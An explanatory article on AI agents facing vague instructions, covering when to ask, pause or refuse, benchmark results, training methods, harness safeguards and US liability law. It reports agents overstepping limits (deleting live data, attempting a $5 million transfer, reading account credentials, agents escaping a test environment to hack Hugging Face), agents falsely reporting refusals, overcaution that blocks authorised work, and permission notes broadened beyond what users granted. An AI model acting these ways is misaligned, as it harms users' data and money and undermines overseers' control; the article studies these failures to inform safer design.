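Suppose a user tells an agent to "keep the web server stable this week", and the next day the maker of the server software releases a fix for a serious security flaw. The instruction could mean that the agent should change nothing, or that it should keep the site running. The reading that changes least leaves the server open to attack, so doing nothing is not a safe baseline here, just as it wasn't for the car on the winding road.

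This is a good objection to the least-change version, but not to conservative readings in general, as long as D includes the harm of waiting. The agent could test the fix on a copy of the server, install it with the old version ready to restore, or turn off the vulnerable feature until the user replies. It still has to estimate how dangerous the delay is, and may be wrong. A deployer that runs servers for customers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance that the agent may install urgent security fixes.

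Caution can also make a task fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase her personal data, and an employee tells an agent to remove her records. The agent archives them because that is easier to undo. The employee then wrongly tells the customer that the data is gone, and the company may be breaking privacy law. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the opposite problem, in which an agent finishes its task but causes damage that the user overlooks because the task looks complete.

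The agent can fix this by reporting what it did, what it left undone and why. In the branch example, it could write: "I deleted 12 local branches whose work is already in the main version. I kept 2 with unfinished work and didn't touch the 20 on the shared server. Do you want any of those removed?" Liu and colleagues give no credit to an agent that stops halfway without saying so, since the user learns nothing. They consider it even worse for an agent to take the irreversible step and then tell the user it refused. A harness can guard against false reports by building the list of completed actions from its own records rather than the model's account.

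Another objection is that an agent may not know which actions are small. Deleting a file from a synchronised folder on a laptop removes it from everyone's computers, even though it looks like a local change. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment and deleted a volume that held live data. Anthropic lists this as a distinct type of mistake, in which an agent wrongly assumes that a shared resource is only for testing or that a branch is its own.

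The agent needs to check who owns a resource and what else uses it, because telling it to prefer local actions won't fix this problem. If it can't find out, the harness should assume the worst. Waghmare and Sufi's system does this by treating unrecognised tools as irreversible. This causes more interruptions until someone classifies the tool, which seems acceptable for a deletion but would be annoying for a search.

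### Refusing and pausing

Pausing and refusing both stop an agent from taking the next step, but a paused agent can continue once the user answers its question. After a refusal, the user has to change the request, find someone else with the authority to approve it, or do the work another way.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an agent can pause usefully. If a manager says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why, and it should ask for exactly those details. If it can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check and hand the problem to a person if the check fails. If the next step would make a binding commitment that nobody has approved, it should prepare everything, state what it is about to do and request approval. In each case the agent names what is missing, so the user knows how to restart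 the work.

Refusing only the dangerous step of a vague request is nearly always better than refusing the whole job, because very few requests are too vague for any work at all. An agent told to "wipe whatever we don't need" from a live server can still list what is there and find out which programs use it, but it should refuse to delete anything until it knows more.

Even a cautious attempt is wrong if the action has no smaller or reversible form. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure that Microsoft's security testers recorded, in which a personnel agent dismissed an employee after someone had asked only for advice on managing poor performance. An agent can draft a dismissal letter, but the dismissal itself has no partial form. Neither does a large payment when the agent doesn't know who should receive it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and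 only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

A cautious attempt is also wrong if the plausible meanings conflict, so that any progress towards one would cause serious damage under another. For example, suppose a user tells an agent to "leave only the correct version of the accounts", but two files disagree and the agent can't tell which is right. Deleting either one might destroy the correct version.

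In most of these cases the agent should ask before it refuses. Refusing is better when an answer wouldn't settle the matter, for example if the user doesn't know which file is correct or has no right to delete a colleague's work. If the user replies "you decide", the agent learns nothing new about the accounts.

### Is refusal worth its cost?

The case for refusing is that it works even if the user is tired or careless. Such a user might click through a confirmation without reading it, but can't click through a block on deleting a shared database. The user can still delete the database by hand, and will probably look at it more closely when doing so.

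The argument against frequent refusal is that it makes an agent useless and may make its users less safe. Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission requests, and people who are tired of obstacles may use it. Written warnings can also make a model overcautious. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian added a safety policy to the instructions of an agent running on GPT-4o, the share of properly authorised tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4%. Enforcing the policy in the harness, with a separate model to judge whether the user had given approval, raised the figure to 92% and blocked more of the dangerous actions.

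That result, from only 24 authorised tasks, suggests that the drawbacks of refusal depend heavily on how a designer implements it. With a general warning, the model has to infer when caution applies, whereas a harness can block a specific action for a specific reason and allow it once the user supplies what was missing.

Liu and colleagues built their test to catch both kinds of error. Each of its 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. However, asking a question and refusing both count as holding back, so a designer would need another measure of how often a short answer from the user could have let the agent complete the task.

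### When nobody can answer

An agent that works overnight or on a schedule can't rely on a reply. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the software prompts the user. If the agent is running where no user can respond, the software ends the session.

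Ending the session prevents further damage from the agent, but it can leave a job half finished, like the cancelled flight with no replacement. A better design would have the agent finish the reversible work, leave the system in a stable state and prepare the irreversible step without taking it. For the branches, it could delete the 12 finished ones, save a list of the rest and leave the question for the morning. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent also report what it tried, what stopped it and what the person needs to decide.

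An agent can't always wait until morning. In the earlier example of a hospital booking system running out of disk space, the agent should take the step that is easiest to reverse, such as moving old log files to another disk. Before leaving an agent in charge of such a system overnight, the deployer should decide what the agent may sacrifice and whom it should alert if every available step is irreversible. The deployer can foresee that emergency much more easily than the agent can resolve it.

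## Do today's agents ask when they should, and can they be made to?

An agent can protect a user from a vague instruction only if it notices that information is missing and holds back. Researchers have started to measure how often agents do this, usually by giving them deliberately vague tasks in a test environment where mistakes are harmless.

### How often agents guess

In July 2026 Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They drew each task from a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They wrote a complete instruction for each task, then varied how clearly it states the action (four levels), how clearly it identifies the target (four levels) and the blast radius (two levels). That makes 32 versions of each task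 and 2,208 prompts. The target, for example, ranges from a single object named in full to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects. The files, tools and correct action are the same in every version of a task.

Five agents, each pairing a harness with a model, ran the prompts with approvals switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run and counted the agent as overstepping if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The table gives percentages of all runs.

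| Harness and model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Only planned or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

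The remaining runs ended in other ways, such as with an empty message. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for overstepping, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. So with every pairing, an agent that acted was more likely to overstep than to do the job safely.

Vague targets reduced safety the most. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% were safe, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what a user wants done to a particular file, but if three files fit the description, it can only pick one or ask.

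Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. But a very vague action gives an agent less to ask about. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness about the action, but only 49.6% at the fourth.

The extent of the possible damage, or blast radius, made almost no difference to how agents responded. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained, low-impact setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one, while refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Under the rule for when to ask, agents should need less doubt to ask a question when the possible loss is larger. The test may understate their caution, because only the wording of the instruction changed, and an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way.

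Agents were most likely to overstep on shared systems that control running software. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert may edit a rule that covers many. The rate was 59.8% on tasks that involved directing traffic or managing deployments and 77.2% on tasks that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% elsewhere. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from few tasks.

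Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, inexpensive models, and much stronger ones have come out since. The results are a reason to be careful about leaving agents like these unattended, but a poor guide to how often the best agents of late 2026 overstep.

### Newer models and permissions that last too long

Some newer models do much better when told to be careful. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on 200 simulated high-stakes tasks. In each task, an agent that looked around would find a reason to check with the user, such as something irreplaceable in a folder it was about to clear. The agent had standing instructions to take care with irreversible actions and to check with the user "when warranted", and it had a tool for messaging the user. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 went ahead without checking with the user in only about 1%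 of runs.

The researchers then gave the agents a history from an earlier session, in which a user had asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The table shows how often agents later took the dangerous step without checking, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

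| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

A model used as a judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's original permission. One by Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user doesn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended "Just proceed." Narrower notes might not solve the problem, because even those the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes also made it less careful.

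Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction to wait, while these agents kept a permission for too long. Having the harness enforce a scope of autonomy, as in OpenAI's guidelines, could help in both cases.

An agent can also get a vague task right by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites with a first-person view of the user's surroundings. It reviews 78 runs, across four models, in which the agent chose the right item after a request that called for clarification. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer that settled which item the user wanted in only three of the 78. A designer who counts only correct results would record all 78 as successes, although most depended on a lucky or well-informed guess.

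### Gaps that an agent doesn't notice

Whether an agent asks depends heavily on what is missing from its instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version had full instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent may do were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of 20 pairings of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and stayed within all the limits.

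Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated gain in success from answers |
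|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

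With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The estimated gain from asking is roughly the share of runs in which the agent asked, multiplied by how much an answer helps. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and an answer would have turned about 76% of those from failure to success, for a gain of about 24 points. When the limits were missing, an answer would have done the same for about 65% of the runs in which agents asked, but they asked in only 4.9%. If they had asked as often as they did about missing goals, and answers had helped at the same 65% rate, the gain would have been about 21 points instead of 3.2.

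An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, so it has a reason to ask. But agents rarely ask about a limit they have no reason to think exists, because they can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing.

The zero success rate for missing limits looks worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules they hadn't been told. The test environment also included tools that gave access to protected information. Still, an agent could have guessed some of these limits. Most careful contractors would not open a file of master passwords to create a folder, even if nobody had forbidden it. But when the task was to create a storage bucket, agents without the stated limit read the credentials for the whole account in all three runs, while agents with full instructions left them alone.

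If Heyneman never mentioned a budget, even a model trained to ask about gaps in its instructions might not have noticed the omission, because it could negotiate a sponsorship without a budget. This is another reason to have the harness hold back financial commitments.

An earlier study, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this result, but the two studies use the word "constraint" differently. *LHAW* removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 vague versions, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the original instructions. On short jobs using software tools, answers about missing constraints helped a great deal, raising Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks from 36.7% to 77.5%. In *LHAW*, though, a constraint is often something the agent needs in order to finish, such as what counts as a "top" customer.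 An agent listing top customers notices that gap as soon as it starts, but it may never discover an unstated ban on opening a file.

In LHAW, asking usually helped, though by very different amounts. With the question tool, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% on code repairs and asked in 81% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and didn't improve, but it had started higher, at 79%. Pu and colleagues also noticed that removing a detail could be safer than making it vague. Agents often made confident assumptions about a phrase like "the file", but sometimes realised that something was missing when the detail was left out entirely. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous. Everyday instructions like "clean up my email" are vague in this way, rather than missing a detail entirely.

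### Training a model to ask

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions, but the reward is hard to choose. A model rewarded for every question will ask all the time, while one rewarded only for correct answers may never learn that asking helps.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. One teaches the model when to ask, using training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

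| Training question | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The second reward teaches the model what to ask. A separate copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

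The model's reward is 0.3 times this gain, within fixed bounds. For example, if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 50%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6, and the reward is about 0.48.

For example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table had one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, the user rephrased the question, and the model then gave a wrong answer. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

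On 1,952 questions about financial documents, the larger trained model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Before this stage of training, it had asked about none. Trained without the first reward, it asked about only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Trained without the second, it still asked about 76.3%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the researchers let the model judge its own questions as it learned, instead of using the unchanging copy, it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous ones.

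The model asks for clarification on 26.0% of clear questions, and only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 that need it and about 22 that don't, so roughly three-fifths of its interruptions would be unnecessary. A model trained with a newer method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a different test and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

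Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk to answer questions, and neither of its rewards depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. This is a more basic limitation for a designer worried about deletions, because the model would learn to treat an ambiguous order to wipe a server the same way as an ambiguous trivia question. A developer could increase the penalty for guessing before an irreversible step. Ji and colleagues recommend training that links caution to irreversibility, but they didn't test it.

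### Adding questions without retraining the agent

Many harness makers and deployers can't retrain the model they use, but they could instead add a second, smaller model alongside it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, to monitor an agent handling customer-service requests. After each tool call, this "clarifier" either asks the user a question or stays silent.

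Its reward is similar to CIGAsk's second one and measures how much an exchange with the user raises the probability that the clarifier assigns to the user's true goal. Staying silent earns zero, so a distracting question is worse than none. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions. If it had volunteered them, the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking generic questions.

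The clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, and added only 0.3 steps per task. When the researchers instead used an untrained model more than four times as large, it asked over twice as many questions and success was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. As they raised the maximum number of questions allowed, success climbed from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell.

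A gain of 3.7 points is small, but one of the agents succeeded only 18% of the time even when given the user's full intentions. It succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions and 17.8% with the clarifier, so asking questions closed nearly all of the gap.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier checks the result of a tool call before deciding whether to ask the user. That works when a search fails, but after a deletion it is too late to ask. A harness maker who adopted the idea would need to run the clarifier before any call that might be irreversible.

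The easiest method is to change only the prompt. Agents can report how confident they are, but low confidence might mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and asking the user helps only when the request is unclear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent score both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score is 0 if the user specified everything, 0.5 if at least one preference is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this score is 0.5 or above.

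Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. A score of 1 meant that the agent asked about every vague task and no others. Agents that reported a single confidence figure averaged 0.18 on the shopping tasks and 0.39 on the household ones, and the alternative Matsnev tested raised these averages to 0.46 and 0.68. The gains varied widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 went from asking questions on 30% of the vague tasks to 83%, but GPT-5.1 only went from 8.5% to 10.5%, and most of its questions were about clear tasks.

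The extra instructions also made the agents slightly worse at their main job. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, but for GPT-5.1 on simulated versions of real websites it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action itself. A deployer could probably limit this drop by requesting the estimate only before risky steps, though Matsnev didn't test that.

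### The same model in a different harness

Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to question the user, but they didn't isolate the cause.

The extra questions didn't make the agent safer. It overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and safe successes were less common in Codex (15.5%, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode). It seems to have asked more often in cases it would have handled correctly, and kept guessing in many of the dangerous ones. A harness maker therefore can't show that its agent does less damage just by advertising how often it asks.

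In AM-Bench, most of the difference between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of the vague runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A deployer therefore has to test the combination of model and harness it offers, because it can't rely on the model developer's figures or on the harness maker's tests with another model.

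A sentence in the standing instructions can have a similar effect. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the agent asked the attentive user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The questions added 25.6 points to its score with the attentive user and 16.7 with the busy one. A deployer who writes "don't bother the user" is therefore giving up some measurable performance.

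### How far the evidence goes

These experiments make it hard for a designer to claim that agents can't be made to ask. Matsnev's method needs only a new prompt, and training the larger CIGAsk model took about 22 hours on eight high-end chips. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the best models will nearly always check before a plainly dangerous step if instructed to, provided no earlier permission interferes. The experiments don't show how much weight a court would give such evidence.

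It is less clear that asking prevents damage. The training and prompting studies measured correct answers, finished tasks and well-chosen questions, but none counted wrongly deleted files. UnderSpecBench measured that kind of harm, and the harness that tripled the rate of questions didn't reduce it. Some newer tests are closer to what a designer needs. *RealCLI* (2026), for example, includes casual requests to do something irreversible and checks whether the agent asks for confirmation first.

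Simulated users are also more helpful than real ones. Matsnev's agents automatically received the complete goal when they asked about a vague task, and the simulated user in LHAW knew exactly which details were missing. A real user may not know which backup is current, may answer a different question, or may approve whatever appears on the screen. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when Claude Code showed them one. In UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench nobody replied, so those tests show whether agents ask but not what happens after they get an answer. AM-Bench's estimated gains assume that every answer would have been complete.

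The benchmarks also don't show how often real instructions are vague, which largely determines how annoying a cautious agent would be. Half of Matsnev's tasks were vague by design. If only 5% of a deployer's requests were ambiguous, about 85% of the questions from a model that asked at CIGAsk's rates would concern clear requests.

Makers of agent harnesses can more easily find out whether agents ask when they should than academic researchers can, because their software already handles real requests. They could record each question an agent asks before an irreversible step and count how often the user's answer changes what the agent does.

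## Does existing law require designers to build agents this way?

As of early December 2026, no court or statute has imposed a general duty on designers to make AI agents ask before they act. A designer whose agent guesses wrong may still be liable under older rules on negligence, defective products and contracts. But few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a guide by the British law firm Burges Salmon.

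### What the first lawsuits are about

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming public nuisance and unfair competition. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies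 that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Four advocacy groups had sued five developers a few days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a separate claim by a nonprofit law group. These suits are mainly about agents that escaped their makers' control, and the Hugging Face agents had no customer who could have clarified their instructions. If the claimants win, designers will learn more about containing and monitoring agents than about when an agent should ask a question.

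Amazon's case against Perplexity is more relevant because it concerns what a user's permission allows an agent to do. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the company from using the agent in Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what the customers had allowed. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Asking users for confirmation would not have solved Perplexity's problem, because it also needed Amazon's permission.

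The trade publication PYMNTS describes another case, in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling may help claimants sue a supplier as well as the business that used its product, but it doesn't require the product to ask users for clarification.

American regulators are relying on existing law too. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new legislation. The agency has begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies to record who authorised each task and which limits applied. A harness that requires confirmations would produce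 part of that record automatically.

No lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion is publicly known. *Nine Seconds*, a warning to businesses from the American law firm Wilk Auslander, nevertheless uses the deletion as its example of how AI litigation begins.

### How a negligence claim would work

The elements of negligence are much the same in all common-law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates.

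To decide whether a company was careless, American courts sometimes use a formula from Learned Hand, the judge in the T.J. Hooper case. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L:

B < P × L

This is close to the rule for when an agent should ask a question, but it applies to a design that many people use. Suppose a harness carries out a million permanent deletions a year. One in 1,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs the user $400 on average, for a total loss of $400,000. Confirming a deletion takes five seconds of the user's time, worth about five cents, so confirming all of them costs users about $50,000 a year. The harness maker spends another $30,000 a year on the feature, which brings the cost of the precaution to about $80,000 a year.

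If users catch half the mistakes, the confirmation prevents $200,000 of losses, and leaving it out looks careless. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, the confirmation prevents $54,400 of losses, and the harness maker has a reasonable defence for leaving it out. That defence covers only the confirmation, so the claimant could still argue that a trash folder with a 30-day delay would have cost less and prevented more losses.

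Real companies rarely have such tidy figures, and there is little agreement yet on what a careful AI company does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says this makes it harder for claimants, but quotes the law professor Anat Lior's view that courts don't always need to understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should adopt a similar rule for AI models. A claimant could then take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

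That would help in a case like PocketOS, where nobody had requested a deletion. It would help less when a user says "clean up my email" and the agent deletes old mail, because the two sides would disagree about whether the agent had done anything wrong. eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the PocketOS agent wrote that it should have asked Crane first or found a non-destructive solution. A claimant would surely quote that passage, although such confessions are weak evidence.

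The claimant must also prove that a question would have made a difference, usually by showing that the user would more likely than not have stopped the deletion. The designer could cite the 13.6% figure again and argue that this user would probably have clicked "yes" like most of the testers. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing the idea of "loss of chance" from medical malpractice law. When a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award damages equal to the total harm multiplied by that chance.

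Suppose a user lost work worth $10,000 and would have had a 40% chance of stopping the deletion if the agent had asked for confirmation. The user would recover nothing under the usual test and $4,000 under loss of chance. If the chance were 60%, the user would recover the full $10,000 under the usual test and $6,000 under loss of chance. Loss of chance suits confirmations well because they catch only some mistakes, but American courts have mostly confined it to medical cases.

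### Is an AI agent a product?

A claimant may prefer to sue under product liability law, which applies only if the agent counts as a product. The American Law Institute's summary of that law defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people buy and use them in a similar way. Courts have disagreed about whether software qualifies.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but only for defects in the app's design, not for ideas the chatbot expressed. An agent that deletes files should be an easier case, because the complaint is about an action rather than words. However, a court might treat an agent custom-built for one business as a service, and product liability usually does not cover services.

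Even if a court treats an AI agent as a product, the designer isn't automatically liable. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies most readily to manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design. Herbosch notes that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, which require courts to judge whether the company could reasonably have made the product safer. In a longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Even if courts agreed, leaving a confirmation step out of the harness would still be a design choice.

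### Lost data, lost money and contract terms

The economic loss rule may be the biggest obstacle to most claims about agents. Someone who loses only money, without injury or damage to property, usually can't recover it by suing for negligence. Courts worry that one accident can spread financial losses almost without limit, and they expect businesses to deal with such risks in their contracts.

The Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019) show how strict the rule can be. A leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and nearby businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't sue in negligence for their lost income. The car rental firms that lost access to their bookings after the PocketOS deletion would face the same objection.

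They might rely on an exception from J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory (1979). A contractor was slow to renovate an airport building, and a restaurant that rented space there lost business. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor even though they had no contract, partly because the work was meant to affect that particular tenant and the harm was easy to foresee. A rental firm could make the same argument against a company that runs its booking software. The argument would be harder to make against Anthropic, which had no reason to know that the firm existed.

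It is less clear whether a deleted file counts as damaged property. In a 2003 insurance case, Ward General v. Employers Fire, human error had wiped a company's database. A California appeals court held that this was not a "direct physical loss", since the equipment was unharmed. However, in Thyroff v. Nationwide (2007), New York's highest court allowed a claim for the wrongful taking of electronic records, as if they were paper ones. Each side in a dispute about an AI agent could cite one of these cases, but neither was about negligence.

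Ramakrishnan proposes relaxing the rule for some AI cases, so that developers would owe a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That duty might apply if an agent used a stray key to destroy a company's storage. It probably would not cover many ordinary mistakes about what a user meant, such as misreading "old" in a request to delete old newsletters.

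A user who paid for the agent can also sue under the contract, but suppliers commonly exclude claims for lost data and profits and cap damages for the rest. If the cap equals the previous year's fees, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Some courts refuse to enforce such terms after gross negligence or deliberate harm, and consumer law may limit them further. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out that contracts are less useful to victims who aren't parties to them. The cap doesn't apply to these victims, but the economic loss rule may still limit what they can recover.

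### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California has removed one possible defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all three kinds of designer, so a harness maker cannot defend a claim by arguing that the model deleted the files on its own.

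The statute creates no duty to build agents that ask. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or another ground for liability, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. After a case like PocketOS, a harness maker could argue that nobody would expect a failed login to lead to a deletion, or that the customer left a powerful key in an ordinary file. The first argument is getting harder to make as developers warn customers about this kind of behaviour.

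The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products throughout the United States. People could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would also limit the use of contract terms to avoid liability. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which could keep the economic loss rule from barring claims. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

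The bill is not law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, it wouldn't specifically require an agent to ask, and a claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the design.

### The closest statutory model

An older American law does give businesses a direct reason to build in a confirmation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, covers contracts made through computers. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review, so the term includes both a simple online checkout and an AI agent.

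Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 10, and the shop's website accepts the order without showing a summary or offering any way to correct it. Under section 10, an individual may avoid the effect of an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The shopper must also:

- promptly tell the shop about the error and that the order was unintended
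- take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the shop asks
- not have used the goods or received any benefit from them.

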